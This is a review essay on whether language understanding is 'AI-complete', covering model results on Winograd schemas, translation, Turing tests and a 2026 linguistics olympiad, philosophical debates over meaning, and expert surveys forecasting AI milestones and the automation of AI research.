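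*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a more recent trial, conducted in Finnish, where the researchers expected imitation to be harder. Judges identified the model correctly in 17 of 36 games, wrongly in 16, and could not decide in three. The model met the preregistered standard that judges should do no better than chance, but a trial of 36 games could easily have missed a moderate ability to spot the machine.

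### Languages the models hardly knew

Models have read enormous amounts of English, so a good result in English may come partly from memory. The International Linguistics Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, avoids this by using languages that contestants have almost certainly never seen. Each problem gives a few sentences or words with their translations, and the contestant must work out the rules and apply them to new examples. For example, if *mata-li* meant "she sees" and *mata-no* meant "she saw" in an invented language, a solver might guess that *-no* marks the past, then check the guess against the other sentences.

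In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the five unpublished individual problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. The languages were Central Alaskan Yup'ik, Yélî Dnye, Iquito, Sakurabiat and Komnzo. Members of the official jury marked the answers of five systems, including their explanations of the rules, by nearly the same procedure they used for the 255 students. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 earned 79.5 points, which would have placed it fourth and was above the lowest gold medal score of 70.0. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash earned 60.5, enough for silver.

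Other systems scored far lower. The researchers combined the best answer to each task from four mid-sized models with public weights. This combination got 20.3 points, and at least half of the students scored higher. Outside teams also entered programs that had to run on a single modest graphics chip in 30 minutes. The jury marked two of these entries, which got 5.9 and 2.5 points and would have finished in the bottom 5%. In automatic marking, the ten best small entries did better at translating from Komnzo into English than at any other task, but none produced a single fully correct translation from English into Komnzo.

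The jurors also noticed that students tended to build one compact account of the language, while the strong models reasoned from one question to the next, partly because the researchers had asked for an explanation with each answer. Gemini gave one explanation of the Yélî Dnye colour words for the earlier questions and a different, correct one when a question asked about them directly. The models also missed broad patterns. In Komnzo, some students found a short element, *-a-*, that appears in sentences about the more distant past, but none of the models isolated it. Even so, most of what was hard for students was also hard for the models.

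Memory may still have played some part. English Wikipedia has an article on each of the five languages, and nine large models answered multiple-choice questions about the languages with 73% to 94% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. The models did much worse at recognising actual words. When the researchers removed the language names and background notes from the problems, Claude's score on automatic marking fell from 60.1 to 57.2. That drop could be chance, but the uncertainty runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 10, so the experiment does not rule out some help from memory. A model might also recognise a language from its words alone. Scores fell clearly across the models only for Yélî Dnye.

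The opponents were gifted teenagers, not professional linguists, and they had six hours for the whole set.

### The tasks side by side

| Task | Status | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | Close to human scores since November 2019 (90.1%) | Answers were on the web; 13.6% of items yield to word association; the test is a weak measure of common sense |
| Translation | In 2025, human versions reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs | The best system scored 11.5 out of 100 for Maasai; raters often disagreed |
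| Questions about short texts | Not at human level in the 2023–24 tests: the best model got 83%, and a typical person about 96% | Old models, and only 40 questions |
| Turing test | In 2025, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games | Five-minute chats, mostly small talk, and the model needed a persona; a stricter test of an apparently older model found the opposite |
| Analysing unfamiliar languages | Gold-medal score in the 2026 olympiad (79.5 points) | Five problems, with students as the comparison; memory may have helped a little |

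## Was the completeness claim refuted, sidestepped or borne out?

Language models now do well on many tasks that people once called AI-complete. These results fit three accounts of what that means for the completeness claim.

- Refuted: models understand language without being generally intelligent, so the claim was false.
- Sidestepped: models became fluent by a route that bypasses understanding, so nobody has yet tested the claim.
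- Borne out: models became broadly capable as their language improved, so the claim was roughly right, but generality came by degrees.

Researchers who accept the same scores disagree about which account is right. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a survey of 480 natural language processing researchers that asked whether a model trained only on text could ever, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of those who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

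Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thought models such as the company's LaMDA already understood a wide range of concepts. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun thought a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, however long it was trained. Others compared the models to libraries, which hold a great deal of human knowledge but aren't intelligent.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

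Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the best-known case that a system can produce fluent language without understanding it. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent a speaker can use it to convey, such as the wish that someone open a window. A listener understands an expression when she identifies the right *i*. Training text contains expressions but not intents, so they argue that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn the pairs.

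Their thought experiment runs as follows:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages along an undersea telegraph cable.
2. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time predicts B's replies accurately. O has never seen any of the things the messages mention.
3. O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. While A chats about her day, O does well, because such messages mostly keep people company and only have to hang together.
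4. A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on. O doesn't know what rope or coconuts are and replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply.
5. A bear attacks A, who has grabbed some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O cannot help.

Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2 with a plea like A's, and it generated the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!" They didn't think more text would solve the problem, because people constantly find new things to say about a changing world, so O would have to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies.

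That holds only if O cannot generalise usefully. In the story, O generalises by treating words from similar contexts as interchangeable. But a learner that had worked out from text how ropes, weights and levers affect one another could answer a new question about catapults without a stored reply.

The bear example is also a doubtful test of what a system can't do without a link to the world. A asks for advice in words, and people have written a good deal of such advice, probably including survival guides and engineering textbooks in a language model's training text. O has read only two people's small talk. A cleaner test would be to ask O to pick out the coconut from a row of objects, but no system that handles only text could do that, however well it reasons.

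Another of Bender and Koller's examples avoids this difficulty. Suppose a model has read all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but has never seen a program run. They say it could not work out what a new program will output. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get some meaning from these tests, provided that its developer had equipped it to recognise them. This concession weakens their argument, because other text also pairs questions with answers or actions with results, which makes it hard to say which text is pure form.

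### Meaning as relations, and meaning from other inputs

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the premise that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Justice" has no object to point at, "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although nobody has ever built one, and a treaty stays in force if someone burns the paper it is written on.

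Their main example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, make them too small to see, or track them entirely online. People would still call them stamps, because they pay for them to have letters delivered. On this view, the meaning of "stamp" lies in its relations to "pay", "letter" and "deliver", which philosophers call the word's conceptual role.

People with these concepts wrote the training text, so it carries traces of how the concepts are related. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning these relations to working out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements. They agree that the octopus doesn't know everything people know about coconuts, such as what one looks like. But people knew a good deal about water before discovering that it was H₂O, and the discovery enriched a concept that already had meaning.

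The stamps show only that meaning does not always depend on having met the object. Whether a language model has learned the right relations is a separate question, on which Piantadosi and Hill cite studies of models' internal workings. In one, a model trained only on text had internal values for colour words that reproduced key features of how colours relate to one another. In another, models needed only a few examples linking words to real things to line up their existing relations with the world. These results are hard to explain if text contains no information about anything outside language. Piantadosi and Hill still call the evidence partial, and they think the richest understanding may require experience of acting in the world.

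Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, from conversations labeled as successful or not, or from reading exercises with the correct answers supplied.

Many current models have had training of this kind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, uses "LLM" for models that may also process images, computer code and commands to other software, and defines an agent as a system that acts, observes the effects and adapts. An agent that runs the Java program it has just written can read the output, which Bender and Koller's Java learner could not do. So even if their argument is sound, it applies much better to GPT-2 than to the systems people use now.

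*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several other sceptical objections. Yildirim and Paul credit models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, but not with concepts grounded in the world. Goddu and colleagues deny that models have real beliefs. Van Rooij and Guest call AI systems decoys, because good performance on a task can mislead researchers into seeing human-like thought. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) takes the middle position that models acquire the skills text can convey but miss those that come from a lifetime of using language with a body and among other people.

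People can defend the completeness claim by saying that models bypass understanding, but they can then no longer use it to predict which tasks machines will fail at. Bender and Koller discussed programs that learned to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They wrote that if these programs ever matched ordinary translation programs, accurate translation would not require understanding. Bar-Hillel had reasoned in the opposite direction, starting from the knowledge needed for translation and concluding that machines could not do it well unaided.

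### Knowing a language and using it

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes knowing the rules and patterns of a language (formal competence) from using language to do things in the world (functional competence). Functional competence draws on four abilities that are not specific to language: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and reasoning about other people.

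They base the distinction on evidence from the human brain. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow computer code or listen to music. Some people who have lost almost all language after a stroke can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Conversely, people with semantic dementia can still speak but may no longer know that pumpkins are orange.

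Mahowald and colleagues use this to reject the common inferences that a system good at language must also be good at thinking, and that a system bad at thinking can't be a good model of language. They judged that models had largely mastered formal competence in English, while their functional competence was patchy. For example, a model might continue "Arthur doesn't own a dog" with "The dog is brown".

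The completeness claim can mean two things, depending on whether understanding a language requires only formal competence or functional competence as well. If it required only formal competence, GPT-2 would already come close to refuting the claim. But Bar-Hillel's argument concerned functional competence, since his reader needs to know how big toys and pens are. The four functional abilities make up a large part of general intelligence, so if a machine has to master all of them before it counts as understanding language, the claim is close to true by definition. It is a real prediction only if one can test understanding without also testing general intelligence.

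Studies of models during training have found that formal competence comes first. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked OLMo 2, which passed 80% on the BLiMP grammar test within 25 billion tokens of training. It needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on questions about what someone with a false belief will think, and its scores on them remained erratic. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that the shift to well-formed prose came between 5 and 13 billion tokens, with no matching jump on tests of mathematics, world knowledge and common sense.

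*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that the distinction between the two kinds of competence needs more justification. Even if adults use different brain mechanisms for each, language and thought may not develop separately in children.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for a separation between formal and functional competence inside five models. For each of ten tasks, five formal and five functional, they found the model's circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task while the rest runs on values from a different input. Circuits for formal and functional tasks had little in common, but neither did the circuits for different formal tasks, so the models had no single language network like the one in the brain. When the researchers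 tried each circuit on the other tasks, formal and functional circuits each did better on tasks of their own kind, so the two kinds of competence are partly separate in these models.

Further training has since narrowed the gap. Developers first adapted models to particular tasks or connected them to outside tools such as calculators, then relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) calls this a central way of improving reasoning. In 2025, Hanna and colleagues thought such training had markedly improved reasoning but left a clear gap. Some of the best-known failures were seen in older models. Mahowald and colleagues reported that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had trouble with large sums. More recently, Claude Opus 4.8 reached a gold-medal score in the 2026 linguistics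 olympiad.

Much of the improvement came from training aimed at reasoning. This pattern counts against a strong version of the view that the claim was borne out, in which a machine that masters language gets everything else with it. It fits a weaker version, in which models understand more as they acquire the other abilities that understanding draws on.

### Moving the goalposts

Critics of language models are often accused of moving the goalposts. They say a task needs real understanding, then decide that it never did once a machine can do it. This happened with chess and with the Winograd schemas, which two of their designers judged a poor measure of common sense after programs had passed. Opinion about translation changed with less argument. Lenci (2023), in *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems*, remarks that nobody credits programs like Google Translate with human-like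 understanding, although a person cannot translate from Chinese without knowing Chinese.

The critics reply that the tests were only ever proxies. A comprehension test is informative about people because people who pass it can usually do much else, but the same may not be true of a machine.

Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which each question has an argument and two statements, and the reader must pick the statement that fits. One argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The two statements are that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. The language model BERT scored close to humans. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer, and when they rewrote the questions to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

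Dismissing a test that a machine has passed is justified when critics can show, as they did here, that the score depended on something other than following the argument. If the only new fact is that a machine passed, dismissing the test changes the standard after it has been met. The evidence on the Winograd schemas is mixed, because word association cannot account for the scores but models often picked wrong explanations. Lenci objects that translation programs exploit correlations between texts in two languages. Because this objection concerns how the programs work, it would stand even if their translations were perfect.

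Bender and Koller are less open to the charge, because they said in 2020 which kinds of request a system trained only on text would fail to handle. However, their prediction is hard to refute because it has no deadline. They said only that the system's use of language would "eventually" diverge from that of someone who knows the world.

### Performance, mechanism or experience

People who agree about the facts can still reach different verdicts, because they define understanding in different ways.

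Some define understanding by performance. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) say that a system understands a subject if, on questions drawn from that subject, its average score reaches a passing grade, say 0.7 out of 1, and its probability of giving a ridiculous answer is tiny, say below 0.001. Wrong answers and "I don't know" are allowed within limits. The limit on ridiculous answers takes a lot of testing to check. If one answer in a thousand were ridiculous, a tester would need about 3,000 random questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that the models of 2024 met the standard on narrow subjects, such as the capitals of countries, but not on larger or more demanding ones.

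Others define understanding by mechanism. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, holds that someone understands a message if they form an internal representation similar enough to the one intended. He imagines a table listing a sensible reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any test, but people don't understand by looking things up in a table. On this definition, a model could match people on every test and still have sidestepped the claim. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) concludes that models reach human scores on several language tasks while processing language in very different ways. The difference matters only if understanding has to work as it does in people. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be more than one kind of understanding, including kinds that people don't have.

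A third group holds that understanding requires experience. In Mitchell and Krakauer's account of the argument, people know what a tickle is because they have bodies, and a model that uses the word has never felt one. The philosopher John Searle reached a related conclusion in 1980 by imagining a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The answers would convince a native speaker, but the man understands no Chinese. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, thinks that models understand, and cites Anders Søgaard's argument that language understanding can be unconscious. But he concedes that no clear criterion separates real understanding from a perfect imitation.

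If understanding requires experience, test results cannot settle the completeness claim. A machine might do everything that people can do and still understand nothing.

Bar-Hillel, Pierce and Bostrom all wrote about what machines could do, so performance is the fairest standard for judging the completeness claim. By that standard, the view that language models sidestepped the claim becomes weaker as they pass harder tests, and the main disagreement is over whether the claim was refuted or borne out.

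### What would tell the accounts apart

| Observation | Account it would support |
|---|---|
| A system understands everyday speech and text as reliably as an adult, but for years cannot learn most of the other things adults can | Refuted |
| A system that matches people on existing tests falls far behind them when testers write new questions without familiar wording or clues | Sidestepped |
| Reliable understanding improves only when reasoning, planning and learning improve too | Borne out |

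No system clearly understands language as well as an adult while lacking general ability. GPT-2 was fluent and far from general, but its understanding fell short of that standard. Specialised translation programs do one language task well, but they do not hold conversations or follow instructions across subjects.

Models have sometimes behaved as the second row describes, as BERT did on the argument test. But the best model did well on the linguistics olympiad, a harder test of this kind, so anyone who thinks the completeness claim was sidestepped now has to explain more than fluency.

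The third row has some support. The best system in the 2025 translation contest was a general-purpose model, not a specialised translator. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared six small models and found that those that predicted text better tended to score higher on common sense and on keeping track of situations. But with only six models, the trend could easily be due to chance.

Even a strong trend would not show that understanding requires the other abilities. Developers train the same model on language, mathematics and code, so its skills would rise together even if none depended on the others. Researchers could test this better by training two models that differ only in that one gets extra practice in mathematics and planning, then comparing how well they interpret ambiguous sentences. They could also disable the circuits that a model uses for reasoning, as Hanna and colleagues'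 method allows, and check whether it still understands which kind of pen could hold a toy box.

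## When did experts expect machines to master language tasks, and when did they?

Researchers who believed the order claim, that machines would master language last or close to last, should have predicted the latest dates for language tasks. Experts have predicted dates for such tasks since the 1960s. Their earliest prediction for automatic translation was far too optimistic, and their 2016 predictions for several language tasks now look somewhat too cautious.

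### Translation by 1972

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, asked experts what science and technology would achieve over the next fifty years. They worked with RAND, an American research institute, and used its Delphi method. Each expert fills in a questionnaire, reads a summary of the other answers, and then answers again, sometimes giving reasons for disagreeing. This is meant to let experts consider each other's views without meeting as a group, where a persuasive speaker can sway the rest. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who answered at least one questionnaire, 42 were RAND staff or consultants.

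One panel proposed inventions that seemed both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and Gordon and Helmer reduced the proposals to a list of 49. Each member then estimated the chance that each invention would arrive in successive periods up to 2013 and beyond. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to work out the year by which each member gave an invention an even chance of arriving, and took the median of those years. The median was 1972 for automated language translators and 1975 for reliable weather forecasts.

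Bar-Hillel had published his case against fully automatic high-quality translation four years earlier. The panel's phrase "automated language translators" sets no standard of quality. If the panel meant translations that a reader could trust without an editor, its date was decades too early. On a looser reading, the forecast was met by the early 1970s, when the US Air Force was already using a program to translate Russian documents into rough English.

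Between two rounds of this study, Gordon and Helmer reworded the question about drugs that control personality, and the median predicted date moved from 2050 to 2000. They could not tell whether the new wording explained the shift, because the panel was small and its membership had also changed.

### How the later surveys work

Most of the recent expert forecasts come from surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey. The team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. The survey asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as translating as well as an amateur. To keep it short, the team asked each person about only a few milestones, chosen at random, so as few as 24 people gave estimates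 for some of them.

The researchers estimate when a task will be feasible, not when someone will do it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 survey, counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. A milestone can therefore be met before any such system exists, which makes it hard for an outsider to say afterwards when it was met.

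A combined date takes three steps to produce:

1. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them receive the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and name the years. The other half receive the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 from now, and name the probabilities.
2. The survey team fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. The curve gives that person's chance that the task will be feasible by any future year.
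3. The team averages all the curves. The combined forecast is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining the forecasts both require judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance that a task will be feasible within ten years at 60%, 60% and 6%. The average is 42%, so the combined forecast doesn't reach 50% until more than ten years from now, although two of the three think the task will probably be feasible by then. Using the median answer of 60% instead would give an earlier date.

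The form of the question matters at least as much. In 2023, some respondents were asked how likely machines were to outperform people at everything within given numbers of years, and their combined forecast was 34 years. Others were asked how many years it would take to reach given probabilities, and their combined forecast was 17 years. Nobody knows which form produces better forecasts, so the team weights them equally.

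An even larger gap separates the answers to two questions about human-level AI. Grace and colleagues define "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the 2016 respondents gave the first an even chance of arriving within 45 years and the second within 122 years. The people asked about occupations had just estimated when machines could do particular jobs, such as surgeon, and thinking through examples may have made them more cautious. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap.

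The sample could also bias the results in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about the field. In the 2016 survey, people who did not reply had on average worked in the field longer than those who did (11.1 years against 8.6) and had more citations. But neither seniority nor citations predicted the dates respondents gave, so these differences probably mattered little.

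### Five language milestones from 2016

The dates in the fourth column come from other people's tests and claims. All of them are open to dispute, because no panel of judges decides when a milestone has been met.

| Task | Criterion | Even chance by | Arguably met | On whose judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | About as good as someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating, for most kinds of text and most popular languages | 2024 (8 years) | By 2025 | Human raters in the 2025 WMT contest |
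| Transcribing speech | As good as a typical person, with varied accents and a noisy setting | 2024 (7.8 years) | Unclear; claims date from 2016 and 2022 | Microsoft and OpenAI, about their own systems |
| Simple Python code | Concise, efficient, readable code for algorithms like quicksort, given only a specification and examples | 2024 (8.2 years) | 2021 to 2023, on a loose reading | OpenAI, about its own models |
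| High-school history essay | Would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 2026 (9.6 years) | Late 2022 or early 2023 | Graders hired by OpenAI |
| Best-selling fiction | A novel or story good enough to reach the New York Times best-seller list | 2049 (33 years) | No clear case | Nobody |

The case is strongest for translation, because the raters did not work for the companies whose systems they scored. At WMT they preferred at least one program to the human translators in most language pairs, and programs that beat those translators should also beat a bilingual amateur. The failure on Maasai does not weaken the case, because the criterion covers only popular languages. But the criterion specifically includes Chinese, the language on which the raters agreed least. The contest also shows only that programs had reached this level by 2025. They may have reached it some years earlier,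 when the raters and texts were different.

The summary of the 2016 survey overstates the translation forecast. It says AI will "outperform humans" at translating languages by 2024, but respondents were predicting when a system would be about as good as an unskilled bilingual.

Speech transcription is the most doubtful of the four earlier milestones. Microsoft announced in October 2016, five months after the survey opened, that its system made no more errors than professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone calls. Those calls do not cover noisy rooms or a wide range of accents. In 2022 OpenAI said its Whisper system was approaching human-level accuracy and robustness in English, but did not claim that it matched people. The faulty transcripts at WMT in 2025 do not settle whether machines have reached the milestone, because the contest did not test whether a typical person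 would have transcribed the same recordings better.

The Python criterion requires a program to write code for quicksort, a common sorting method, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted this way. In 2021 OpenAI reported that Codex, a language model trained further on public code, solved 28.8% of a set of short Python problems at the first attempt. GPT-4 solved 67% in 2023. Both models' training data almost certainly included many copies of quicksort, so they had far more to work from than the criterion allows. Respondents who pictured a program inventing the method from examples would say that these results do not meet the criterion, while those who pictured a useful programming assistant would say that they do.

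OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, a test for American high-school students that includes essays. Experienced graders hired by OpenAI marked the written answers. The result deserves some caution because OpenAI was reporting on its own product, and a timed exam essay is not quite the same as homework. A newly written essay passes software that looks for copied text, but schools have since adopted software meant to recognise machine writing, and it is unclear from the 2016 wording whether that counts as a plagiarism detector.

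Nobody has yet had to decide whether a machine has met the best-seller milestone, but it will be hard to judge. The milestone requires a book "good enough" to reach the list, which is not the same as reaching it. Sales also depend on publicity and the author's name, so a dull book by a machine might sell because people were curious, while a very good one might go unnoticed. Only 27 people estimated when machines would reach this milestone.

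Even with generous resolutions, these results do not show that the 2016 researchers forecast badly. Each date marks an even chance that a milestone will have arrived, so about half of all milestones should arrive early if the forecasts are good. The essay and code milestones arrived roughly three years early, if one accepts the loose reading of the code criterion. They arrived together because large language models made both possible, so they are better understood as one surprise than as two independent errors.

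### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of scores on a fixed test avoid most of these disputes. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had paid forecasters predict the best score that any system would reach on several tests by the middle of 2022. The tests included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects such as law, medicine and history, and MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Steinhardt published the results in 2022 in *AI Forecasting: One Year In*.

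| Test | Best score in 2021 | Median forecast for mid-2022 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MATH | 7% | 12.7% | 50.3% |

The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025. Google's Minerva, a language model trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, passed 50% in one year. Progress was much faster than the forecasters predicted on the two tests made of written questions, but slower on a third test, which measures how well image recognition withstands deliberate tampering.

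Steinhardt's forecasters were mostly not AI researchers, but researchers have made similar errors since. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one edition of the test, matching the 2030 forecast. The test's problems change over time, and scores on later editions may be lower.

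Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, as did Todd himself. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. By spring 2026, superforecasters seemed to have adjusted. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they gave a median date of 2028 for AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks taking an expert at least eight hours, while experts gave 2030 and the public gave 2037.

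### How the dates moved

The series that began in 2016 has repeated its main questions three times.

| Answers collected | Respondents | Even chance of machines better at every task | Even chance of machines better at every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Baobao Zhang, who also worked on the 2016 survey, and her colleagues ran another in 2019 and reported it in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Their respondents gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. That group's combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could easily be chance. Even fewer people answered each milestone question, so the 2019 dates for individual language tasks are weak evidence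 of any change.

The date had barely moved by 2022, when AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave it as 2059, later corrected to 2060. In the 2023 survey it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and Grace and colleagues mention both among the events of an unusually busy year. They had also widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but found that this made no notable difference to opinion.

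Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. Fluent chatbots seem to have changed researchers' minds about general intelligence more than about particular skills. Part of the difference is arithmetic, however, since a task already expected within five years cannot move thirteen years earlier.

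A further reason is that Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it. This makes the surveys comparable, but it meant that in autumn 2023 respondents were estimating when AI would write a good history essay, months after OpenAI had published GPT-4's exam results. The method also cannot represent a task as already done, because a gamma curve gives no probability to the past. A future date for such a task may mean that respondents thought AI still fell short, that a few of them had not kept up with its progress, or only that the curve had to start from the present.

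The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises them as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The dates in the table come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. The expected wait for machines better than people at every task had fallen from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18. The team sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10% of those invited replied, a lower rate than in 2016. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because the survey draws its names from conferences where those companies now publish less. If those researchers expect faster progress than others do, the survey's dates are later than a fuller sample would give.

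### The order researchers expected

The 2016 answers also show which skills researchers expected to come before others.

| Task | Years from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 5.6 |
| Answer simple factual questions using the internet | 7.2 |
| Handle telephone banking as well as human staff | 8.2 |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | 8.4 |
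| Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 9.8 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 10 |
| Translate a newly discovered language from a single parallel text | 16.6 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 43.4 |

Most of the language tasks fall in the middle of the forecasts, close to assembling LEGO. The researchers expected machines to master telephone banking more than twenty years before competition mathematics, although the banking milestone included unusual requests and customers can phrase their problems however they like. These answers do not fit the order claim. Only two language tasks, writing a best-selling novel and translating an unknown language from one document, were forecast much later than the rest.

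None of the 32 milestones was full natural language understanding, so a respondent could have held the order claim and still given these answers. She might have thought that machines would translate and answer questions without really understanding, and that understanding would come last. Bar-Hillel would have found this harder to say about translation. The forecasts show that researchers had stopped expecting the practical tasks to wait for general intelligence, since they expected those tasks sooner than machines that outperform humans at every task, which they put 45 years away.

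Respondents expected their own profession to be automated much later than language tasks. These are their median estimates of when machines could do particular jobs better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues list them by the region where respondents studied as undergraduates.

| Occupation | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 years | 10.6 years | 10.2 years |
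| Retail salesperson | 18.8 years | 20.2 years | 10.0 years |
| Surgeon | 46.4 years | 41.0 years | 31.4 years |
| AI researcher | 80.0 years | 123.6 years | 109.0 years |
| Every occupation | 130.8 years | 168.6 years | 104.2 years |

These figures put the automation of AI research somewhere between 2096 and 2140, but the respondents' forecasts are inconsistent. Those who had studied in Asia expected every occupation to be automated almost five years before AI research, which is itself an occupation. The sample as a whole expected machines to do every task better than people in 45 years, and those machines would have to be better at AI research too. The dates are therefore poor estimates of when AI research will be automated, although they show that respondents expected it to be among the last jobs automated.

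People may find it easier to see what is hard about their own work. When respondents in 2023 named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, their most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics (91 mentions), followed by the sciences (77).

Automation of an AI researcher's job looks closer when the question breaks the job into tasks. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could download and fine-tune a large language model by itself. They put replicating a high-quality machine learning paper 12 years away, and researching and writing one 19 years away, in about 2042. A system that could do all of this would do much of an AI researcher's job, and AI systems now do a growing part of it.

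Researchers were also sceptical in 2016 that automating AI research would set off an intelligence explosion. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that the argument for one is broadly correct. Of those who answered, 29% said likely or quite likely, 21% said about even, and 50% said unlikely or quite unlikely. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every task two years after machines first matched the high-level standard. Most expected the pace of technological progress to increase dramatically in time but doubted that it would happen suddenly, with a median probability of 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

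More recent evidence suggests researchers now take the automation of their own work more seriously, though none of it repeats the 2016 question. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, then mathematics, and eventually AI development, turning from assistants into autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would happen after that, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at AI companies.

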